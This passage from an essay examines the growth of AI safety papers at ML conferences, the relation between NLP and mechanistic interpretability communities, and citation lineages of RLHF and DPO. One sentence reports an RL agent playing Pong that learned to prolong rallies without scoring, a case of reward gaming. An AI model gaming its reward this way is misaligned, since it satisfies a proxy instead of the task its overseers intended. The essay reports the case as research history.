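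The compilers describe the share of linked papers as "slightly shrinking", but it fell by 40 percentage points, from 56% in 2019 (5 of 9 papers) to 16% in 2026 (150 of 954). The 2019 share is imprecise because it is based on nine papers, and one more or one fewer linked paper among them would move it by 11 points. If we treat the nine as a random sample, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the 2019 share runs from 27% to 81%.

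Leaving out 2019 gives a better test. Subtracting the 2019 and 2026 papers from the totals leaves about 445 linked papers among some 1,340 from 2020 to 2025, or one in three. The share in 2026 was about half that, so "slightly" understates the fall whichever starting year we use. Some of the fall could still come from the data. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, as well as 45 ICML papers whose texts the compilers couldn't retrieve, though the share would only be 20% even if all 45 had links. The list may also omit newly founded safety groups, which would make the share look smaller than it is.

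Between the two years, papers linked to dedicated safety organisations rose from 5 to 150, and papers without a detected link rose from 4 to 804. Papers without a detected link made up about 85% of the increase.

### Why the share rose

One possible explanation is that academics took up safety topics. They may instead have continued their existing work but described it as safety, or the classifiers may have defined safety too broadly.

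The number of papers counted as safety research certainly depends on how the category is defined. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026), a personal blog post, puts 953 posters, or 17.6%, in a category for safety, alignment and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). That is almost as many as the Tracker found at ICLR and ICML together. The blog's categories overlap, however, so a poster could count as safety because of a minor theme.

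Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. Only 27.3% of them fell into Silva and Oduro's safety class, while 31% went to reliability and 32.1% to general machine learning. Yet the two studies report similar overall shares of safety papers, 2.8% and 3.1%. Similar totals therefore don't guarantee that two studies are describing the same papers or the same people.

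A broad definition of safety explains little of the rise, though. The Tracker's classifier used the same rules every year and labeled only 0.3% of papers as safety papers in 2019. If it mislabeled a constant share of ordinary papers, that share was at most 0.3%, so these errors could explain very little of the 8.3% in 2026. Silva and Oduro's most questionable choice is to count interpretability as safety, even on toy models, if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason. Interpretability and monitoring together made up 55.9% of their safety papers in 2020 and 32.5% in 2025. Excluding both, the share of safety papers still rises about twentyfold, from 0.2% to 4.3%.

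Relabelling is harder to rule out, partly because the classification rules relabel some work automatically. Silva and Oduro classify an attack on a narrow image model as reliability research and an attack on a large language model as safety research. A professor who attacked image classifiers in 2018 and chatbots in 2024 has therefore moved from reliability to safety, perhaps without any change in method or motive. Many researchers could have made this move, since robustness, the largest of Toner and Acharya's three areas, consisted mostly of such work on image classifiers. Authors can also add a sentence about safety to the abstract, and the models were given only the title and abstract.

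The second stage of Silva and Oduro's study was meant to filter out papers that use safety language only superficially, and it removed 31% of the candidate safety papers. They also report that safety papers became more committed to their subject as their number grew. If a fashion for safety language explained the growth, we would expect the opposite. But this finding relies on their least reliable label, which had a kappa of 0.46.

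The evidence for adoption is mostly the large number of papers without links to safety organisations. The LessWrong post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* reaches a similar conclusion from a different collection. Its author, a former quantitative trader new to the field, started with about 350 safety papers and gathered about 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's model Claude then read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently judged to be about safety. The collection has since grown to nearly 4,000. The author thinks people "playing the university/academic game" wrote the vast majority, but this is an impression, and the post has no data on the writers' careers.

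In the post's data, about 5,000 papers that Claude did not confidently class as safety research cited at least three safety papers. That suggests researchers outside the field read a fair amount of safety work, though we don't know which papers were on the starting list. If it included well-known papers on RLHF, almost any paper on training chatbots might have been counted.

The rise is too large to be a classification error, and most of it came from outside the safety organisations. Neither team followed individual authors over time, so it is unknown how much of the rise was new interest and how much was old work under a new name. Either way, the growth came from academics new to the subject, who could have entered it without meeting the people already working on it.

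### New authors and merged groups

Network scientists distinguish growth, in which new nodes join a community, from merging, in which several communities become one (*Data-driven Computational Social Science*, 2020, a survey). Palla, Barabási and Vicsek (2007), in *Quantifying social group evolution*, tracked both among more than 30,000 physicists over 142 months of co-authored papers. They found the communities in each month, then overlaid consecutive months to match earlier communities with later ones. A merger appears as two communities in one month that become one in the next, and growth appears as one community with more members.

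Palla and colleagues also found that large communities lasted longer when their membership kept changing, even when nearly all their members were eventually replaced. The arrival of many new authors at conferences could therefore be a single community renewing itself, without a second one joining it.

*Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) measured a similar influx of new authors into research on large language models, using 16,979 papers from January 2018 to September 2023. The share of first authors who had not previously co-authored an NLP paper was 41% in 2022 and 49.5% in 2023. Only 57% of the 2,746 newcomers in 2023 had an earlier paper in another field, although the abstract describes them as coming from other fields of computer science. Many of the rest were probably new to research.

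The newcomers often published in the same category as authors with an NLP background, but they wrote more on image models, applications of ChatGPT and the natural sciences, while the NLP authors wrote more on interpretability, summarisation and evaluation. Movva and colleagues write that people without an NLP background were using language models "in their home fields". Nobody has published the same analysis for safety papers. It would show how many authors came from robustness, NLP or reinforcement learning, and how many were students whose first paper was about safety.

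When academics start writing safety papers, it can look like a merger if an analyst defines the groups carelessly. Suppose there are ten alignment researchers and ninety academics, each with four co-authors, all within their own group. None of the 200 ties crosses between the groups, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 0. Then ten of the academics, no two of whom have worked together, each write a safety paper alone. If everyone with a safety paper counts as a safety researcher, the safety group grows to twenty members and holds a fifth of the tie ends. The ten newcomers' 40 ties to their old colleagues now count as crossing. That is 20% of all ties, compared with 32% expected by chance, so the ratio rises to 0.63, although no one has gained a co-author and the original alignment researchers still have no ties to academics outside their group. To avoid this, an analyst would have to assign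 people to groups by what they did before the period under study and keep those labels fixed.

*Complete trails of co-authorship network evolution* (Lee, Goh and colleagues, 2010) followed fields of theoretical physics from their beginnings. Small isolated groups of co-authors appeared first, then joined into a giant component shaped like a tree, where removing one tie could cut off a whole branch. Later, large loops formed, giving many people more than one route to each other. By the same pattern, a merger of alignment and academic researchers should begin with a few joint papers between separate groups, then produce enough of them, with different authors, that the two sides would stay connected if any one person left.

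Even then, an analyst would need to know whether such ties were increasing faster than elsewhere in AI research. *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024) addresses this by comparing language-model papers with two control groups, one of other machine learning papers and one of papers that do not use language models. A study of safety papers could use computer vision papers, for example, as a control group. If vision researchers also began working more with people at companies and nonprofits after 2022, a similar rise among safety researchers would be part of a general change in AI research.

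## Interpretability: two communities studying the same language models

Interpretability is the largest subject among the safety papers at the main machine learning conferences, and academics were working on it long before most of those papers appeared. Since about 2021, two groups of researchers have been trying to explain what happens inside language models, often with the same tools. NLP interpretability developed in university departments, while mechanistic interpretability developed around a series of company reports and the alignment forums.

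*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives a history of the two groups. It appeared at BlackboxNLP, the NLP group's own workshop, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count some of Saphra's earlier papers as NLP interpretability. The history therefore comes from the NLP side, although they discussed it with leading figures on the other.

### Two starting points

By 2016 NLP researchers were publishing detailed studies of how neural networks handle grammar. One of their main methods was probing. A researcher feeds sentences to a trained network, records its activations (the numbers it computes along the way) and uses them to train a small classifier that predicts some property of the words, such as part of speech. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the activations contain that information. NLP researchers soon found problems with the method, since some probes seemed to extract more information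 from random representations than from trained ones. They responded with better baselines and simpler probes. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and it quickly became one of the most popular workshops at ACL conferences. In 2020 ACL gave interpretability its own track.

Mechanistic interpretability began with image models. Chris Olah coined the term, which first appeared publicly in 2020 in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers about circuits. A circuit is a group of connected components that together do a recognisable job, such as detecting curves. Olah has said he wanted a name that distinguished circuit analysis from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a model's answer and which most interpretability work on images used at the time. Few machine learning researchers were then paying attention to NLP. Saphra found that over three times as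 many ICML 2020 papers referred to CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, as to any ACL conference.

In 2021, members of the circuits group who had moved to Anthropic began studying transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the resulting split between the two communities a historical accident. Circuit analysis had been new in computer vision, but its aims and methods continued work that NLP researchers had been doing for years, and the newcomers did not engage with those researchers.

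Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP or even outside machine learning. They often joined because they believed that language models threatened humanity's survival and that understanding them would reduce the danger. MATS became one of the main ways into the field. Until mid-2023 the newcomers mostly shared results on blogs, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some alignment researchers argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed, and mechanistic researchers may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

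Conference databases therefore contain little of the mechanistic side's work from before 2023.

### The rediscovery complaints

In 2023 mechanistic interpretability researchers began to publish at academic conferences, and NLP researchers complained on social media that they were presenting known methods as new. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a professor at the Technion and a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper failed to engage with about five years of work on its subject. Dan Hendrycks, whom the compilers of the 2020 safety bibliography had found hard to classify, was a co-author of that paper. Michael Saxon complained that some people who studied language models did not engage with the ACL literature.

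Saphra and Wiegreffe quote six such posts, which show that the irritation was real but not how often rediscovery happened. Some are less pointed in full than in the excerpts. Andreas wrote "we" and didn't name the mechanistic community. Yoav Artzi used "not new" to describe an ability of language models, which he compared with an example from a 2014 paper.

The history of activation patching is a more specific case. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe the method as three runs of a model. For example, to find which parts of a model keep track of the landmark in a prompt, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and saves its activations. Then she runs it on the same sentence about the Colosseum, and it answers "Rome". In the third run she repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's activations with the saved ones. If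 the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Unlike a probe, the method tests whether the model uses the information.

In 2022 Neel Nanda, one of the best-known researchers in mechanistic interpretability, published a popular guide to the field. He credited activation patching to the ROME paper by Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited facts stored in a language model. But as Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had each applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Nanda also classed activation patching as mechanistic but the ROME paper, which relies on it, as not mechanistic.

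By 2025, some of the credit for patching had returned to earlier work. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka trace the technique to causal mediation analysis, a method from causal inference. Their table of milestones includes the method's 2020 application to the language model GPT-2 but omits ROME. They list the 2020 study under circuit discovery, so it appears as part of the mechanistic community's history even though it predates that community's work on language models.

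A count of cross-citations would miss the mistake in Nanda's guide. A mechanistic researcher who cites ROME for the technique is citing work that the guide placed outside the field, so the citation links the two communities, but the credit goes to the wrong people. Complete rediscovery is harder to detect, because researchers who don't know about earlier work don't cite it.

### Sorting authors by whom they know

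Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses of "mechanistic". The narrow technical sense covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, and the broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers whatever the mechanistic community produces, and the broad cultural sense covers all research on interpretability. The two cultural senses do not depend on method. A probing study from an NLP department is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow cultural one, even if a former MATS fellow could have run the same experiment.

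In their history, Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by the narrow cultural sense of mechanistic interpretability. According to a footnote, they assign a paper to mechanistic interpretability if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the alignment community around it, and to NLP interpretability if its lead authors have close ties to the ACL interpretability community. This rule, based on the authors' networks and backgrounds, suits a history of two social groups, and Saphra and Wiegreffe did not use it to measure anything.

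Labelling researchers by their position in the co-authorship network would be a poor basis for a co-authorship test. Suppose twenty researchers form a circle, and each has written one paper with each neighbour. The network has twenty ties and no communities, since every position in the circle is like every other. An analyst who knows that two neighbours write for the Alignment Forum labels them and the eight people nearest them as mechanistic, and the other ten as NLP. Eighteen of the twenty ties then join members of the same group. Homophily is 90%, compared with 50% by chance, and the observed-to-expected ratio for ties between the groups is 0.2.

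A null model that shuffles labels would not reveal the problem. Only 20 of the 184,756 ways to choose ten people out of twenty leave so few ties between the groups, so the separation would look highly significant even though it reflects how the analyst divided the people.

Saphra and Wiegreffe's rule is only partly circular, because how someone entered the field doesn't change. A MATS fellow who now writes only with NLP professors would still count as mechanistic, and her papers would add ties between the groups. But the NLP label depends on close ties to the ACL interpretability community, so an academic who moved towards the mechanistic community might lose the label and stop counting as a link. Labels for safety and ethics researchers can have the same defect. Andreas wrote in 2024 that the two kinds of interpretability seemed to differ mainly in "the authors' social network".

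An analyst could avoid the problem by fixing the labels in advance, for example by the subject of each person's doctorate.

### Interpretability within NLP up to 2023

The largest citation study of interpretability, *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), tests the criticism that interpretability research has little effect on how people build NLP systems. It starts with 9,248 papers from ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023, then uses Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, to add every paper they cite and every paper that cites them. The resulting graph has 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations.

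Their broad "interpretability and analysis" category covers any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work inside, including studies of their limitations. They knew the submission track for papers at the two conferences from 2020 onwards. They sorted most of the rest into eleven tracks and a residual class, using a classifier trained on titles and abstracts. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.61 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

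Some disagreement is inevitable because tracks overlap, but the classifier also missed many interpretability papers. On 556 papers that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, it had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.42, so every paper it flagged was about interpretability, but it missed more than half of the interpretability papers. The researchers report an accuracy of 87.8% on the same set, which is inconsistent with these figures. That accuracy implies 68 errors, which with perfect precision would all have to be missed interpretability papers, but the set contained only 50 interpretability papers.

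Mosbach and colleagues consider the classifier's low recall acceptable because it makes their positive results conservative. But it may inflate one result, their finding that most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the track. When the classifier misses an interpretability paper, that paper's citations to other interpretability work count as coming from outside.

Mosbach and colleagues therefore repeated the count using only conference papers with known tracks. Those papers cited interpretability papers 2,283 times, and 846 of the citations (37.1%) came from within the track. The other 62.9% came from outside, so the result holds. Interpretability makes up 477 of the 6,994 papers in their list of tracks (6.8%), so if papers from every track were equally likely to cite it, about 93% of the citations would come from outside. The observed share is roughly 0.68 times that.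 Interpretability researchers favour their own subfield, but much less than members of a closed community would. Other tracks also receive many citations from outside, and Mosbach and colleagues note that interpretability does not stand out in this respect.

They also compared how often papers from different tracks are cited. A few famous papers collect most of the citations, which makes averages unreliable, so they used the citation success index, the probability that a randomly chosen paper from one group has more citations than a randomly chosen paper from another. Suppose three interpretability papers have 2, 10 and 30 citations and three translation papers have 1, 8 and 200. The translation papers have a much higher average, about 70 compared with 14, but the interpretability paper has more citations in five of the nine possible pairings, so the index is 55.6%. For real papers from 2023,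 the index for interpretability against machine translation was 57.1%, where 50% would mean no difference. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models scored higher than interpretability that year.

Interpretability papers also had the second-highest median betweenness centrality of any track, at 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, behind large language model papers at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. Citation counts alone do not explain this ranking, since their correlation with betweenness was only 0.328.

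Semantic Scholar labels each citation's intent as background, use of a method or comparison of results, and separately marks some citations as highly influential. Researchers cited the leading interpretability papers mostly as background, whereas they cited the leading papers on other subjects mostly for their methods. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 22 made a highly influential citation to an interpretability paper. However, 456 papers drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Of those from outside the field, over a third proposed a new method. The same labels would be useful in a study of citations between alignment and academic papers.

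Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people in NLP in the spring of 2024, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. All but five considered interpretability important, and only nine said it did not affect their own work. Most respondents agreed that progress in NLP would have been slower without it, but not impossible. People with an interest in interpretability were probably more likely to answer, and doctoral students made up 41% of the sample.

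The citations and the survey are good evidence that interpretability is part of ordinary NLP research. They don't show how the mechanistic and NLP communities relate, because Mosbach and colleagues put both in one category. Their survey question about everyday use of interpretability concepts gives as examples probing and two terms from Anthropic's work on transformers, "residual stream" and "induction heads". Someone who answered "sometimes" could have been thinking of either community's concepts.

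The graph couldn't separate the communities even with better labels. Every citation in it has an ACL or EMNLP paper on at least one end, so it omits cases where a forum post cites an Anthropic report or one ICLR paper cites another. Mosbach and colleagues did not start from papers at machine learning conferences, at BlackboxNLP or on the forums, where mechanistic researchers mostly published. Without the mechanistic community's internal citations, nobody can calculate how much it favours its own work.

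The survey contains one sign of contact between the two communities. When asked which papers had influenced them, some respondents named mechanistic work from blogs. So at least some NLP researchers were reading the mechanistic community's work by early 2024, though the survey did not cover what mechanistic researchers read.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have counted the citations between the two interpretability communities. The closest available figures are for whole fields and come from *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), which measures citations among NLP, machine learning and computer vision papers from 2015 to 2024. Researchers in each field cited their own field 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would have by picking papers at random. Nearly all citation rates between fields were well below the random level, and NLP was more isolated than the other two.

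These figures make any future citation count harder to interpret, because mechanistic researchers prefer machine learning conferences and NLP interpretability researchers prefer ACL ones. A low rate of citation between them could simply reflect the general distance between NLP and machine learning. A suitable control would be another subject with papers at both kinds of conference, such as training methods for language models.

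*Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), which covers systems that draw conclusions from tables of data, shows how the count could work. It labels each of 181 works with the name its authors used for the task, extracts 8,473 references, finds 999 citations among the works, and measures whether works with the same name tended to cite each other. For interpretability, an analyst could record whether a paper's authors call it mechanistic. That label doesn't depend on whom the authors know, so it avoids the circularity in Saphra and Wiegreffe's rule. Its weakness is that NLP researchers have been adopting the word, for reasons that Saphra and Wiegreffe say include student interest and millions of dollars in grants from charities linked to effective altruism. A rise in citations between papers with and without the label might therefore come partly from NLP researchers who changed their vocabulary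 but kept the same colleagues.

The choice of papers would matter at least as much. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" in April 2025 and found 24 papers. The database does not index forum posts, and some researchers who do this kind of work don't use the term. *Mechanist* (2026) collects about 13,000 studies on the subject and adds research blogs that academic databases leave out. Its purpose was to organise findings about mechanisms, but a similar collection would be a reasonable starting point for a citation count.

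Without citation or co-authorship counts, descriptions of how the two communities now relate are impressions, and they differ. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that the clash led to a "productive dialogue" in which the two sides began to combine their methods. They cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for the history but offer no data on the dialogue. They also write that academics have not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic", whereas Saphra and Wiegreffe had a section called "We are all mechanistic now". *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) ties the field closely to Anthropic, AI safety and effective altruism in a footnote, but adds that academic labs increasingly work on it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues write that scattered communities "increasingly converged under this term".

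Two years after she described a critical divide, Saphra co-wrote that survey with 26 others. They include Hassan Sajjad, who studied individual neurons in NLP models before the mechanistic community turned to language. The survey's history of the field credits probing studies from 2015 onwards, the kind of work that NLP researchers had accused mechanistic researchers of ignoring.

Other papers also have authors from both communities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has 29 authors, about two-thirds of whom listed a company or nonprofit as their affiliation, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety organisation Apollo Research. The rest include Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University, who co-wrote the study by Mosbach and colleagues. Geiger, whose 2020 paper was one of the first to use activation patching, is also an author. *The Quest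 for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability in *Computational Linguistics*. Its 13 authors include Belinkov, who had complained in 2023, and Samuel Marks, some of whose work Saphra and Wiegreffe had classed as mechanistic.

In a co-authorship network, these three papers would create hundreds of ties, 406 of them from the group of 29 alone. That would exaggerate how much the communities work together, because survey organizers often invite contributors from different backgrounds to cover the whole field, and those contributors may never run an experiment together. Geva and Stella Biderman co-wrote both *Open Problems* and the survey by Barez and colleagues, and David Bau co-wrote both *Open Problems* and the survey by Mueller and colleagues. A few people may therefore provide much of the connection. Betweenness centrality would detect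 this, but nobody has published that calculation.

The workshops give a better idea of everyday contact between the two communities. In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that mechanistic researchers had begun submitting to general machine learning conferences but not to specialised NLP venues. ACL's preprint rules, which changed that year, had discouraged them. The separation was never complete. Nanda had published a paper at the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2023, and the workshop's organisers had invited mechanistic researchers to a panel there.

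By 2025, mechanistic work was a normal part of the BlackboxNLP workshop. The workshop's *Call for Papers* (2025) listed it among the topics, and BlackboxNLP (2025) accepted 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts from 99 submissions. The proceedings include a software library for finding circuits, by Michael Hanna, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and two others. The organisers also ran a competition on a benchmark for mechanistic methods, but it attracted only three teams for finding circuits and one for locating the variables that a model uses. Most mechanistic interpretability papers at NLP venues may come from outside the alignment community. *Position* (2026), a paper on explainability research, reports that mechanistic papers make up a larger share of interpretability work at ACL than at CVPR, although the field began in computer vision. The comparison doesn't cover who wrote the papers.

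Citations now also go from the NLP workshop to the forums. For its 2026 challenge to reproduce published findings, BlackboxNLP (2026) cited LessWrong posts by Nanda and other mechanistic researchers alongside papers from EMNLP and its own proceedings. A few years earlier, many NLP researchers did not know this work existed.

The two communities still hold separate workshops. BlackboxNLP (2026) announced its ninth edition at EMNLP in Budapest, while mechanistic researchers planned their own meeting in Seoul in July 2026 (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). The Seoul workshop publishes no formal proceedings, so an analyst who relies on published proceedings would see mechanistic researchers when they present at the NLP workshop but would miss most of what they and any NLP colleagues present in Seoul.

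## Learning from human preferences: citations across reinforcement learning, NLP and alignment

RLHF is a good test of whether alignment research and academic work in reinforcement learning and NLP draw on each other. Alignment researchers turned it into a practical method, and academics then adopted and revised it. The evidence is reference lists and rough citation counts, which show who cited whom at a few important points but not how often reinforcement learning and alignment papers cite each other overall.

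*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version of RLHF that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the language model learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher. Reward models usually rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores. If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability is about 73%.

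### Three papers and their references

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a system learns from people's choices between behaviours instead of from numerical rewards. Academics studied it for years before the term RLHF came into use. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, mainly from OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the idea to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips.

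Sixteen of the 45 works that Christiano and colleagues cite are earlier works on reinforcement learning from human feedback or preferences. They write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as papers by Riad Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of collecting comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and others. Akrour's team had worked on small problems with hand-designed features and had asked people to compare whole runs. By using short clips instead, Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time. They describe their main contribution as scaling up human feedback.

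*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* takes its motive from the safety literature. It cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an article by Stuart Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on the danger that an AI system's objectives might not match people's values. It cites *Concrete Problems* again when explaining a failure in its own experiments. When human comparisons were collected only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

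Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues cite none of the 16 earlier works among their 91 references. Their paper was a project of OpenAI's alignment team. They credit RLHF to Christiano and colleagues and to later OpenAI work on summarising text, and write that researchers originally developed it for simple robots and Atari games. This is defensible if RLHF means the version that works with deep networks, but a reader who learned about the method from this paper would date it to 2017. Christiano and Leike co-wrote both papers, so the link between them is partly self-citation. The main citation path back to the academic precursors is through *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda by Leike and others that Ouyang and colleagues cite, and which cites an academic framework for preference-based reinforcement learning.

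Ouyang and colleagues cite nine papers that used human feedback as a reward in NLP tasks such as dialogue, translation and story generation, and say that this work influenced the OpenAI research they built on. They also discuss alignment research at some length, citing Bostrom on the problems of aligning systems more capable than people, and a 2015 paper on corrigibility (whether a system will let people correct it) as an example of how abstract the field had been. Their paper, which appeared at the main NeurIPS conference, cites an Alignment Forum post.

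In 2023, six researchers at Stanford removed the reinforcement learning from RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual RLHF objective, which is to raise the reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. A constant, β, sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away. The best solution has a known form: multiply the starting probability of each answer by e to the power of its reward divided by β, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Turning this around gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

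reward = β × log(new probability ÷ starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. Suppose β is 1 and a model starts by giving answers A and B a probability of 2% each. If training raises A to 4% and lowers B to 1%, the implied odds that people prefer A are (4 ÷ 2) ÷ (1 ÷ 2), or 4 to 1, an 80% probability. This method, called DPO, adjusts the language model until these implied probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible. It needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

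Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF for language models as "a convergence of two bodies of work", one on training language models with reinforcement learning and the other on general methods of learning from human preferences. They also discuss academic research on preference-based reinforcement learning and on dueling bandits, a simpler setting in which a learner sees only which of two actions people prefer. They list the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues among the algorithms for preference-based reinforcement learning, next to papers on robots. They treat it as one more contribution to an academic literature, as we would expect in a merged field.

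| | Christiano and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Rafailov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works cited | 45 | 91 | 50 |
| The 16 earlier works on human feedback | all | none | none |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | yes | yes | no |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | yes | no | no |
| The 2017 RLHF paper | – | yes | yes |
| The 2022 InstructGPT paper | – | – | yes |

Rafailov and colleagues cite eight academic works on preferences in reinforcement learning and bandits, but none of the 16 that Christiano and colleagues had cited. The only references the two papers share are the Bradley–Terry paper and a book on choice by the psychologist Duncan Luce. A count of shared references would therefore make the two papers look almost unrelated, even though both draw on academic research on preferences.

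The authors' names show a closer connection. Chelsea Finn, Christopher Manning and Stefano Ermon supervised the DPO research, and each had co-written at least one paper that Christiano and colleagues cited in 2017. Finn's and Ermon's were on learning rewards or behaviour from demonstrations, and Manning's was on learning language through interaction with people. Alignment researchers therefore cited these academics' work six years before the DPO paper cited theirs. A co-authorship network built from the three papers would not link the Stanford team to the others.

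### What citation counts miss

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, August 2026) uses four influential papers as starting points, chosen partly because each had more than 1,000 citations on Google Scholar. Two of them are the 2017 and 2022 RLHF papers, whose actual counts are probably much higher.

A high citation count shows that many researchers found a paper useful or felt obliged to mention it, but not that they accepted or even discussed its argument about safety. Rafailov and colleagues cite the 2022 paper for the claim that choosing a model's behaviour is crucial to building systems that are "safe, performant, and controllable". They don't cite Bostrom or Russell, and their opening examples are a coding assistant that should write better code than the average in its training data and a model that should not repeat a common misconception. They also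 tested DPO on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless replies. They took the method and the data from alignment researchers, but little of the longer-term argument.

People had good reasons to use RLHF that were unrelated to that argument. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Fine-tuning their largest model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 needed to train GPT-3. A company that cared only about selling a better chatbot would have adopted the method, and its researchers would have cited the paper.

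The word "alignment" spread along with the method. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), an introductory text, presents direct preference optimization (DPO) as "an alternative alignment method", where alignment means a stage of training. DPO also has its own survey, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). A search for papers on alignment will therefore find many about training chatbots, including some whose authors may have no interest in the problems that alignment research started from.

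*Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, an academic preprint from January 2023, cites the 2018 reward modelling agenda as well as RLHF method papers and academic work on preference-based reinforcement learning such as PEBBLE and SURF. The reference list doesn't show why the agenda was cited, and it may have been one item in a long string of related work. An analyst would have to read the sentences around the citations to find out.

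### What the citing papers took up

To find out what alignment researchers mean by human values, Smart and colleagues read a sample of the papers that cite the four starting papers, two of which are by Anthropic researchers. They searched Semantic Scholar for papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 that cited the four and found 576. They ranked these by citations, dropped papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two team members annotated each paper using 13 questions.

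Smart and colleagues report that 82% of the papers used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% based values on principles. The method maximised some measure of utility in 87% of the papers, 91% did not specify which group's values they meant, and 79% neither defined nor described values. Many papers also adopted Anthropic's criteria that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless, or trained on Anthropic's data. So the citing papers mainly took up the technical core of RLHF, which is people's choices between pairs of outputs and a reward to maximise. Because the sample consists of papers that treat value alignment as a central concern, we expect even less discussion of values in papers that merely use RLHF.

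These percentages vary in reliability. The researchers report about 85% overall agreement between annotators, but the 15 agreement rates in their table average about 70%. Annotators agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences or principles (Cohen's kappa 0.47), and 75.1% of the time on whether it defines values (kappa only 0.22). The figures on human raters are inconsistent. The researchers write that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters, and that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. If both were true, the sample would include about 126 papers with human raters.

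Alignment researchers had often set aside the question of values themselves, so it would be wrong to conclude that academics took their method and dropped their concern with values. Smart and colleagues quote the 2018 agenda's claim that its approach works with any ethical framework given enough feedback, and a 2023 OpenAI paper's assumption that researchers can avoid catastrophic outcomes without first settling what human values are. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of particular people, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not with "human values" in any broader sense.

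The study would be more informative about merging if it had sorted the 94 papers by author background and recorded which ones discussed severe harm from advanced AI. Smart and colleagues mention a subset that treats alignment as essential to averting catastrophe or as a step towards superintelligence, but don't say how large it is. They are also open critics of the field who call their paper a "critical intervention", and their questions are closer to those anthropologists and philosophers would ask about values than to those an alignment researcher would ask about safety.

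### How much NLP cites other fields

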